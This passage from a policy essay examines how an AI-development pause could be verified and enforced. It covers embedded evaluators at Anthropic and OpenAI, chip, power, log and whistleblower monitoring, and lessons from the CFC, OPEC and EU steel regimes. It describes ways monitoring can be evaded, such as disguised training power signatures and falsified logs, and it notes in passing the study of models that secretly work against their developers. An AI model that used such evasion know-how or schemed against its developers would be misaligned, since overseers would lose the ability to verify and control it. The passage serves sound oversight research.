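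METR's willingness to disagree is better documented than most evaluators'. Anthropic's February risk report included a section on the danger from automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions. Anthropic gave METR wider access afterwards, which is some evidence that it did not want a compliant evaluator.

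Accenture is in a weaker position. Anthropic named it as the first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture would therefore fail a test that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

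As late as 5 October, a few days before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

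### OpenAI's four assessors

Ten days after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, highlighted one that gives the developer time to fix problems before the findings are published. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

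| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; freely able to interview only approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
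| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of alignment after training | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only internally |

This work is valuable, and OpenAI says it will provide model checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them, but assessors still see less than an employee could. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

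Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right has some value, since a refusal would attract attention. However, an employee who knows of a secret training run still couldn't speak up without OpenAI knowing.

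They have a recent reason to hesitate. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If they are, inspectors will find it harder to get candid answers from staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

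### Whether an evaluator could check a pause

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. He calls checking this the evaluator's primary function. A team allowed to examine only one training run cannot tell whether the company has started another.

METR is better placed at Anthropic, where its mandate includes company practices. Anthropic says compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives this as a reason to let evaluators see it and report their conclusions. METR could therefore state in January whether Anthropic had begun pretraining early, without revealing the size of the run. That would largely answer Tech Trenches' objection that nobody outside the company can verify the delay.

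Checking a pause would also be easier than the judgements evaluators usually make, because the evaluator has to find out whether a large job ran on a known set of machines. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said that test results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings.

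But a six-person team will not read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that six is small compared with the number at banks. JPMorgan has 65 OCC examiners, which supports his point.

A small team is more likely to catch a breach that leaves many traces. Suppose evaluators can read a random 5 percent of a developer's internal records. If a breach leaves traces in ten of the developer's records, the evaluators have about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one. If it leaves traces in fifty, the chance is about 92 percent. A secret pretraining run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks and leave many traces, whereas a few improper experiments might leave hardly any. These numbers assume that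 the developer doesn't choose which records the evaluators see.

AI tools can help a small team do more analysis, but somewhat less reliably. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and another researcher had six days on site at OpenAI. They had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers, as Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

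### A checklist for an inspector's independence

An experiment in Gujarat, India, is the best evidence on how much an auditor's terms matter. Polluting factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) instead assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, 29 percent of readings wrongly put a factory within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

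The following questions apply the same reasoning, and the lessons of the other cases, to an inspector at an AI developer.

1. Who appoints the inspector? At present each developer chooses its own, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI often approves individual team members too. A public body or the members of the pause acting together could assign evaluators instead. Assignment by lot would be difficult while so few organisations are qualified that Anthropic and OpenAI both use METR.

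2. Who pays? A fund to which every developer contributes by formula would work like the one in Gujarat. A nonprofit that pays its own way avoids dependence on the developer, but its donors may have views about AI as well.

3. Who can dismiss the inspector? Both programmes are voluntary, so a developer could end the access or decline to renew it. An agreement should let a developer remove an evaluator only for a stated cause that somebody else has reviewed, and should treat the loss of access as a reportable event.

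4. Can the inspector look without notice, and in places the developer has not offered? Standing access to the systems that schedule training jobs meets this test better than a list of selected checkpoints. Private interviews with any employee belong here too. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews.

5. Must the inspector report a breach, and how soon? A right to publish is weaker than a duty to report. Time to fix a security hole before publication is sensible, but the same delay could make news of a breach useless. In the earlier five-firm example with a shaky pause, a breach had to come to light within four months, which is how long Apollo's whole assignment lasts. The other members could get immediate notice of a breach, with the technical details to follow later.

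6. How does the agreement protect trade secrets? The inspector can tell rivals only whether a developer has complied, and a neutral reviewer can settle disputes over redactions. Developers have also discussed having their staff observe evaluators at work, which would discourage employees from talking, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. That second rule would reduce leaks, but it would make it harder to compare developers' records, the method that exposed the false Japanese whale lengths.

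7. Does the inspector rotate, and what jobs can he or she take afterwards? American law bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the agency. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Rotation limits the kind of closeness that Beim described, at the price of replacing people just as they have learned the systems. An evaluator who moves between developers also arrives at one knowing the secrets of another, so developers would probably insist on a gap of some months between postings.

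## Measuring compute and research from declarations and data

An inspector inside a firm can miss work that the firm does elsewhere, but outside measurements can sometimes detect it. In the 2010s, air samples revealed a breach of the Montreal Protocol that did not appear in any official production report, though finding it took more than five years.

### How air samples exposed secret CFC production

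The Protocol requires governments to report all CFC production, and by 2010 they were reporting none. CFC-11 was still leaking from old insulating foam and cooling equipment, but scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster than before. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

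Two networks sample the air at 13 remote sites. Scientists know roughly how quickly CFC-11 breaks down in the upper atmosphere, so they can calculate emissions from the change in its concentration. NOAA (2021) estimated that emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 after 2014, with a margin of error of 7,000 tonnes on the increase. The air already held more than five million tonnes of CFC-11, so the extra emissions changed the yearly trend by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Scientists needed years to distinguish such a small change from natural variation.

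Remote sites cannot show where a gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and traced polluted air back with weather models, mainly to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. According to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, around half of the global increase. Emissions of an ingredient of CFC-11 and of a chemical that factories usually make alongside it followed a similar pattern, which pointed to new production rather than leaks from old foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11.

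The response was much faster than the discovery. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case* reported that the Chinese government cracked down on production. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the other sources, because the monitoring networks have gaps. NOAA expects limited damage to the ozone layer, though foam made with the illegal CFC-11 will keep leaking.

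The ozone layer recovers over decades, so it could survive such a delay, but members of an AI pause may have only months to respond. AI training also releases nothing like CFC-11 into the shared atmosphere. Its main outward signs are the chips a developer buys, the electricity those chips use and the abilities of the finished models.

### Counting the chips

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project writes that an auditor must check that the machines it can see are doing what the developer claims, and that the developer isn't using other machines. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both checks. Even a waiting period fails if the developer can run its new model on machines that nobody monitors.

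The search for other machines can start with sales records. Suppose chip suppliers have delivered 500,000 chips to a developer, which declares 470,000 in use, in storage or broken. The developer then has to explain the other 30,000. This comparison misses smuggled chips and chips that the developer rents or buys second-hand. It is also weaker for Google, which designs its own chips and so provides both figures, unless the auditor can get records from the factory that makes the chips.

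*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Chip sales records exist, but a register that matches them with buyers' declarations is still only a proposal. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and would require buyers to get permission before reselling chips.

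Some critics called this kind of chip regulation a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States already controls medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, from the factory to the pharmacy, without making them expensive. The comparison is fair for new chips, but regulators starting a register today would also have to find the millions already sold.

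### Satellite images and electricity meters

Data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out. Analysts can already use satellite images of cooling equipment and substations to estimate how much power a site could use and when a new site will open. But they can't tell from an image whether a site is training a model or serving customers, and they may overlook a small cluster in an ordinary building.

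Electricity meters could also reveal whether a data centre is training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving customers doesn't produce this steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. It needs only one meter for the whole site, provided the meter takes at least two readings a second.

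In simulations, the detector recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of the eight disguises tested worked against it. That disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small training tests, a developer using the disguise also needed about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result.

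All the power readings were simulated, and the training run accounted for 90 percent of the site's peak AI power. The results are therefore weak evidence that the detector would find a smaller run alongside a large customer-facing service. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector.

A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computing a site has done, because some calculations take far more energy than others. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) When the inspector could also rerun the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 percent under the tightest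 restrictions they considered. Meters therefore look more useful for enforcing a ban on large training runs than a quota on R&D compute.

### Cloud bills and job logs

Cloud companies record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they charge for them. An auditor could use these records today. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, also lists "know your customer" rules for compute providers, like those that make banks check who their clients are. But bills show little about what a customer ran, and nothing about machines that a developer owns. Some providers also compete with their customers. For example, xAI has the billing records for the data centre it rents to Anthropic. An auditor would therefore have to collect such records without passing on what they reveal about other customers.

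A developer's own job logs are far more detailed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log the chip-hours of every job, who owns it, when it ran, what code and data it used, and which other job or AI agent started it. The developer would convert different chips into a common unit, classify the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustrative disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and 19 percent to customers.

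Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the developer counts as other kinds of research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capability research, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including some of it. If the share were 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent.

Developers already need much of this information to schedule their machines, so they could start keeping such logs soon. But they control the software that writes the logs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a developer allowed to use 20 percent for capability research could use 26 percent without being detected.

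*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that the method of counting can also create loopholes. Suppose the rules count a new chip as two old ones when it does the work of three. A developer that moves its research to new chips then leaves a third of that work out of the total without falsifying anything. Dean and Larsen would require developers to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could challenge them.

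### Technical proof of what a chip ran

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. Later work has developed several ways to check such an account without trusting the developer. One is hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Cloud companies already sell this as a security feature. But developers under a pause would have physical access to the chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between these products and a system that could withstand attacks from a government with such access.

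FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November, uses mathematics instead of a trusted chip to prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) put the overhead at about 72 times that of running the model normally, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Proving one reply in a thousand would therefore add only 7 to 9 percent. Such spot checks could help show that a developer serves customers with the model it declares, but they would not show what its chips do the rest of the time.

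In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip. The monitor compared the chip's current with a recording of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. If the recording of permitted work is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure.

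Inspectors could also record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this without depending on the operator's own processors, but it doesn't cover undeclared machines.

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that the engineers building such tools are still a small group. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as a non-expert, judged on 1 December that the tools were not ready. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen.

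A pause on pretraining among American developers could work with less technical proof, because an embedded evaluator who can read the job logs would probably notice a run as large as pretraining requires. Chip counts and power bills could be used to check the logs. More technical proof is needed when members suspect one another of falsifying the logs.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that no meter records, such as where a secret project is or the company's real reason for starting it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, both possible today, to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Interviewing employees has a precedent in the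 Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit.

These methods work only if somebody knows about the breach and is willing to talk. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is then 64 percent if 50 people know, but 10 percent if only five do. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know, so whistleblowers may become less useful just as secret research becomes faster.

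Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent cheater. Signing would still give several people a personal reason to find out whether the statement is true.

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but a company's broken promise to other companies might be neither. Dean and Larsen recommend that developers include their compute disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. A false disclosure would then probably violate the law, and safety staff who reported it would have a better claim to protection.

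### What the records leave open

Even with complete records, some work would be hard to classify. Capability research and safety research use the same chips and often the same code, so a reviewer has to understand what a project is for. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This rule would hold back some useful safety work. They admit they have no precise definition, but think the exact line matters little as long as work outside the quota can't improve capabilities much.

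Training a model and serving it to customers look different in many measurements. Kimpson cites two earlier classifiers that told them apart with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, though one detected only 43 percent of training when the training was disguised most effectively. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model generating attempts at a task looks much like one answering customers. A developer may also train on customers' conversations, so Dean and Larsen would have that share of customer use reported separately. Lifland adds that a model officially serving customers could be doing AI research for its own developer. An auditor therefore has to know who requested the work and where the results went.

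Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect a developer that splits a large run into many small ones to stay under a size limit. Adding up the small runs is easier if the logs show which job started which, as they would under Dean and Larsen's proposal.

Small experiments that don't belong to a larger run are a different problem. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

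### Checking limits on research

If developers can improve their algorithms using only a few chips, a limit on compute won't stop them. Lifland warns that unused improvements would build up while large training runs are paused. These improvements could leak to other developers during the pause, or cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes. An agreement might therefore have to restrict research as well.

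Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with such restrictions. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for supervising known organisations, five for monitoring declared chips and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements would be easy to introduce, but most chip monitoring still needs research.

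For known developers, he favours automated review. An AI system would screen code, experiment logs and research documents and pass only possible violations to inspectors, so they would see few trade secrets. But inspectors would still have to make sure the developer submitted everything, and that the system was competent and hard to trick.

Inspectors get a second chance to detect forbidden research when a developer does a large training run. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a developer eventually has to test them on a large cluster. If inspectors review all the training code used there, they can look for methods nobody knew before the restrictions began. This would make secret small-scale research less useful during a pause, though a developer could still save the results for the restart.

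Outside tests of new models are the closest equivalent to the air samples, because a tester can notice unexpected progress without relying on the developer's reports. If a model improves while its developer claims to have stopped capability research, the other members have a reason to investigate. But the tester needs access to the model, and nobody can predict precisely how much a given amount of compute and research will improve it.

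Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts. A few American companies with well-known suppliers are easier to watch than a government with its own secret programme. But companies can't order searches or use intelligence agencies against one another, so a private agreement would depend more on audits that each member accepts in advance.

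### False alarms and missed breaches

Even good monitoring leaves some doubt, and the members have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also a chance to spy. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

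An AI pause involves the same trade-off. Suppose an auditor checks five compliant firms once a month, and each check has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm. That makes 60 checks a year, with an expected 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. If a firm does break the agreement and each monthly check has a 30 percent chance of catching it, the chance that the breach goes undetected for six months is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent.

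The effect of adding a second, independent source with the same error rates depends on how the members combine the two. The last row of the table shows the case where an alarm from either source leads to an inspection, which confirms 90 percent of real breaches and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms.

| What counts as an alarm | False alarms per year | Chance of at least one | Breach unseen after six months |
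|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 1.2 | 70% | 12% |
| Either of two sources | 2.4 | 91% | 1.4% |
| Both sources in the same month | 0.02 | 2% | 57% |
| Either source, confirmed by inspection | 0.12 | 11% | 2.5% |

An alarm is also more reliable when two sources raise it. If a firm is in breach in 1 percent of the months checked, an alarm from one source has about a 13 percent chance of being correct. If both sources raise an alarm in the same month, the chance is about 69 percent. A single alarm therefore justifies an inspection but is rarely enough to accuse a firm.

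These calculations treat each month as an independent chance to detect the breach, which may be too optimistic. Suppose the first source can never detect half of all possible breaches, because they happen on undeclared machines, but has a 60 percent chance each month of detecting any of the rest. It still detects 30 percent of breaches in the first month, but after six months about 50 percent remain undetected instead of 12 percent. A second source that relies on the same job logs would miss the same breaches, so the members would do better to add sales records, a meter outside the developer's control or a safe way for employees to report breaches.

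## Penalties and answers to a breach

After an inspection confirms a breach, the other members must decide how to respond. In the compliance test they end the agreement, which punishes the cheater but also hurts every firm that complied. Oil exporters have looked for a milder response for more than forty years, but unlike European steelmakers in the 1980s, they have had no authority that could fine a member.

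### OPEC and its largest producer

OPEC adopted its first formal quotas in March 1982. Until then, high prices had left members little reason to sell more oil, according to the Economic Research Forum. Then demand fell, new fields in the North Sea and Alaska added supply, and several members exceeded their quotas without penalty. Saudi Arabia acted as the swing producer, adjusting its own output to support the price. It cut production from about 10 million barrels a day at the start of the decade to an average of 3.4 million in 1985, according to World Oil's *Boom to bust the fight for an import fee*.

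Saudi Arabia's policy of offsetting other members' overproduction rewarded cheating. If a member sold 200,000 extra barrels a day and Saudi Arabia cut its output by the same amount, the price didn't change and the member kept the full value of its extra sales. An AI developer that slowed down further whenever a rival sped up would reward the rival in the same way.

In late 1985 Saudi Arabia gave up and raised its output. It also began to tie the price of its crude to what refiners earned from the refined products, which guaranteed refiners a profit margin. Other OPEC members followed, and crude fell to about $12 a barrel in the first half of 1986 (Gately 1986, *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*). The price had been around $27, so Saudi Arabia would have had to more than double its sales to earn the same revenue.

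Gately attributes the collapse to a decision by Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours to win back market share. AOG Digital's *OPEC and How it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes* adds that Saudi Arabia wanted to punish overproducers. Extra sales served both purposes, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The threat to do it again was believable. That October, some OPEC officials feared that further cheating would provoke full production by Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's deal is 1986 revisited*. But the punishment also hurt Saudi Arabia, and its rulers dismissed the oil minister who had championed it.

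In 2016 OPEC joined with Russia and other producers to form OPEC+. On 6 March 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand, Russia declined to join a deeper cut. This was not a breach of an agreement, but Saudi Arabia responded with a price war. It lowered its prices and announced that it would raise output to 12.3 million barrels a day, and on 9 March the benchmark Brent price fell by about a quarter. By 12 April the members had agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day. The price war may have helped to bring Russia back, but lockdowns had reduced demand so much that producers would probably have had to cut anyway.

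### Making members repay their excess

In June 2020 OPEC+ introduced a milder remedy, called compensation. A member that has exceeded its target must later produce below it by the same total amount. (In the lysine cartel, a producer that oversold was supposed to buy the excess from the others.)

OPEC measures overproduction in an unusual unit, the sum of each month's average daily excess, as Argus' *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) explains. A country that exceeds its target by 100,000 barrels a day for three months therefore owes 300,000, which it can repay by staying 50,000 below its target for six months. Argus' *Opec overproducers outline new compensation plans* (2025) describes the plans that seven members submitted in March 2025 for their excess since January 2024. TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 659,000-807,000 bpd of excess oil production* (2026) sets out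 the February 2026 plans of four members.

| Schedule | Excess to repay, in OPEC's unit | Planned cuts below target |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4.203 million | 263,000 barrels a day on average, to June 2026 |
| September 2025 | 4.779 million | 434,000 on average, August 2025 to June 2026 |
| February 2026 | 4.333 million | 659,000 to 807,000, January to June 2026 |

The debt was slightly larger in February 2026 than a year earlier, and the time left to clear it had shrunk from 15 months to less than six. In June the members extended the deadline to the end of December, according to the OPEC statement in Qazinform's *7 OPEC+ countries agree to raise oil output by 188,000 bpd* (2026). TASS's *OPEC+ seven's quota rises by 188,000 bpd in September* (2026) reported that they had still not published a new schedule by 1 September.

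Kazakhstan owed 3.488 million of the February total and Iraq 614,000, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC* (2026). Kazakhstan had promised to stay at least 503,000 barrels a day below its target each month. But in May it produced 1.162 million more than its target after compensation, according to TASS's *OPEC+ 'seven' oil output falls 7.646 mln bpd below target in May* (2026). Even against its target before compensation, it was at least 490,000 over. Foreign companies lead the consortia that run its largest fields, and the government has said it can't simply order them to cut.

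Compensation without a surcharge works like an interest-free loan. A country that overproduces sells its extra oil now, cuts later, and can ask for more time when the cut is due. The other members have few ways to respond. RTÉ reported in March 2025 that Kazakhstan's overproduction had angered them. The next month, eight members tripled their planned output increase for May, which many traders saw as partly a Saudi punishment of Kazakhstan and Iraq.

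### Who complies, and who leaves

OPEC supplements members' own figures with an average of estimates from outside firms, known as secondary sources, but other estimates can differ a lot. Kazakhstan's quota was 1.628 million barrels a day in October 2026. OPEC's monthly report put its output at 1.89 million (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia leads OPEC+ production recovery toward pre-war levels*, 2026), or 16 percent over quota. The International Energy Agency's estimate was 1.76 million (UA.News, *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise oil capacity assessment*, 2026), or 8 percent over quota.

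Iraq reported producing 4.888 million barrels a day that month, while secondary sources estimated 4.491 million and its quota was 4.431 million (UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of production capacity* (2026)). The higher figure made its breach look larger, but OPEC+ was reviewing members' capacity at the time to set baselines for 2027, and high reported output supports a claim to a high baseline.

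For this review, OPEC+ defined capacity as the average output a country can reach within 90 days and sustain for a year, maintenance included (Argus, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). An American consulting firm, which assessed most of the members, put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, close to the International Energy Agency's 4.87 million, but Iraq claimed about 6 million. Iraq's objections held up the review at the 29 November meeting, and the group put off its decision on new targets until June 2027 at the latest (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, 2026). The next day, sources told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership, but Iraq denied it (Khaleej Times, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

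The threat to leave is plausible because other members have left. Angola quit in 2024 after a dispute over its quota, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) left on 1 May 2026 after seeking a higher quota for years (Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash* (2026)). The UAE produced 1.64 million barrels a day more in June than in May (TASS's *OPEC+ June oil output falls 7.111 mln bpd below plan* (2026)), though part of the increase was probably a recovery from the war with Iran, which had disrupted Gulf exports. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35 to 31 percent, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

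Freedom Bunker's *‘Frustrated’ Iraq Again Threatens OPEC Exit* (2026) lists the 11 remaining OPEC members as Algeria, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Iran, Libya and Venezuela are exempt from production limits. Seven OPEC+ countries (Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, Kuwait, Kazakhstan, Algeria and Oman) meet monthly to adjust their output. They agreed to keep their combined quota, about 31 million barrels a day, at its September level through December (Lee, *OPEC+ Countries Maintain Production Levels*, 2026). They have reversed two layers of earlier cuts, but a third, originally 2 million barrels a day, remains (Business Today, *OPEC+ delays 2027 oil output decision as Iraq challenges production review*, 2026).

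Group totals are a poor measure of discipline this year. In May the seven countries produced 21.7 million barrels a day, well below their target of 29.4 million, mainly because war had cut Gulf output. Kazakhstan still produced far more than its own limit that month.

OPEC members have produced more than their quotas 96 percent of the time since 1982, according to Good Authority's *OPEC the phantom menace*, political scientist Jeff Colgan's summary of his own research. This figure alone doesn't show that quotas have no effect, because members may set them low in expectation of some cheating, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC paper tiger new study says yes* points out. It finds Colgan's other test more persuasive. In that test, changes in quotas did not usually lead to changes in production.

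### European steel quotas

The 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community allowed the European Commission to impose production quotas in a "manifest crisis" of falling demand. From 1977 the Commission asked steelmakers to limit their deliveries voluntarily, and they divided the limits among themselves through their association, Eurofer. When demand dropped sharply in 1980, firms cut prices to keep their mills busy and the voluntary plan collapsed. On 31 October 1980, with the consent of the member governments, the Commission declared a manifest crisis and made the quotas compulsory.

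Each quarter the Commission announced percentage cuts for several groups of products and applied them to each firm's output between July 1977 and June 1980. Firms reported their production, and inspectors checked it at the works. The fine was normally 75 European currency units (ECU) for each excess tonne. The Commission could double the fine if a firm exceeded its quota by 10 percent or more, or exceeded it repeatedly. It had to let the firm comment before imposing a fine, and the firm could appeal to the Court of Justice.

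The quotas held better than the voluntary plan. The Commission meant them to last eight months, but they continued until June 1988. Some firms still exceeded them. The German steelmaker Klöckner complained that its quota didn't reflect its modern mill at Bremen, and challenged its quotas and fines in court, largely without success. Unlike Angola, which left OPEC, Klöckner couldn't leave the quota system. The quotas were less successful at supporting prices, which recovered in 1981 but fell again in late 1982. The Commission later added minimum prices for some products.

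State subsidies weakened the quota system, because a firm whose government covers its losses has less to fear from a fine. Governments gave steelmakers roughly 40 billion ECU of approved aid between 1980 and 1985. Unsubsidised firms, many of them German, also objected that the quotas protected weaker competitors. The Commission therefore made aid conditional on closing plants, and firms shut down some 30 million tonnes of yearly capacity. With less capacity, firms had less temptation to overproduce.

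Exemptions also caused trouble. Some products remained outside the compulsory quotas, which gave firms a reason to switch to making them. Firms in exceptional difficulty could ask for a larger quota, but the Commission could keep to its total only by taking the extra tonnes from other firms. An AI developer with a rich parent company resembles a subsidised steelmaker. If a developer asked for extra compute because of its contracts, the regulator would likewise have to take that compute from other developers or exceed the total.

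### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a breach brings a firm a gain G, the others detect it with probability p, and the firm then pays a fine F but keeps the gain. It expects to make G − pF, so the breach doesn't pay if

F ≥ G/p.

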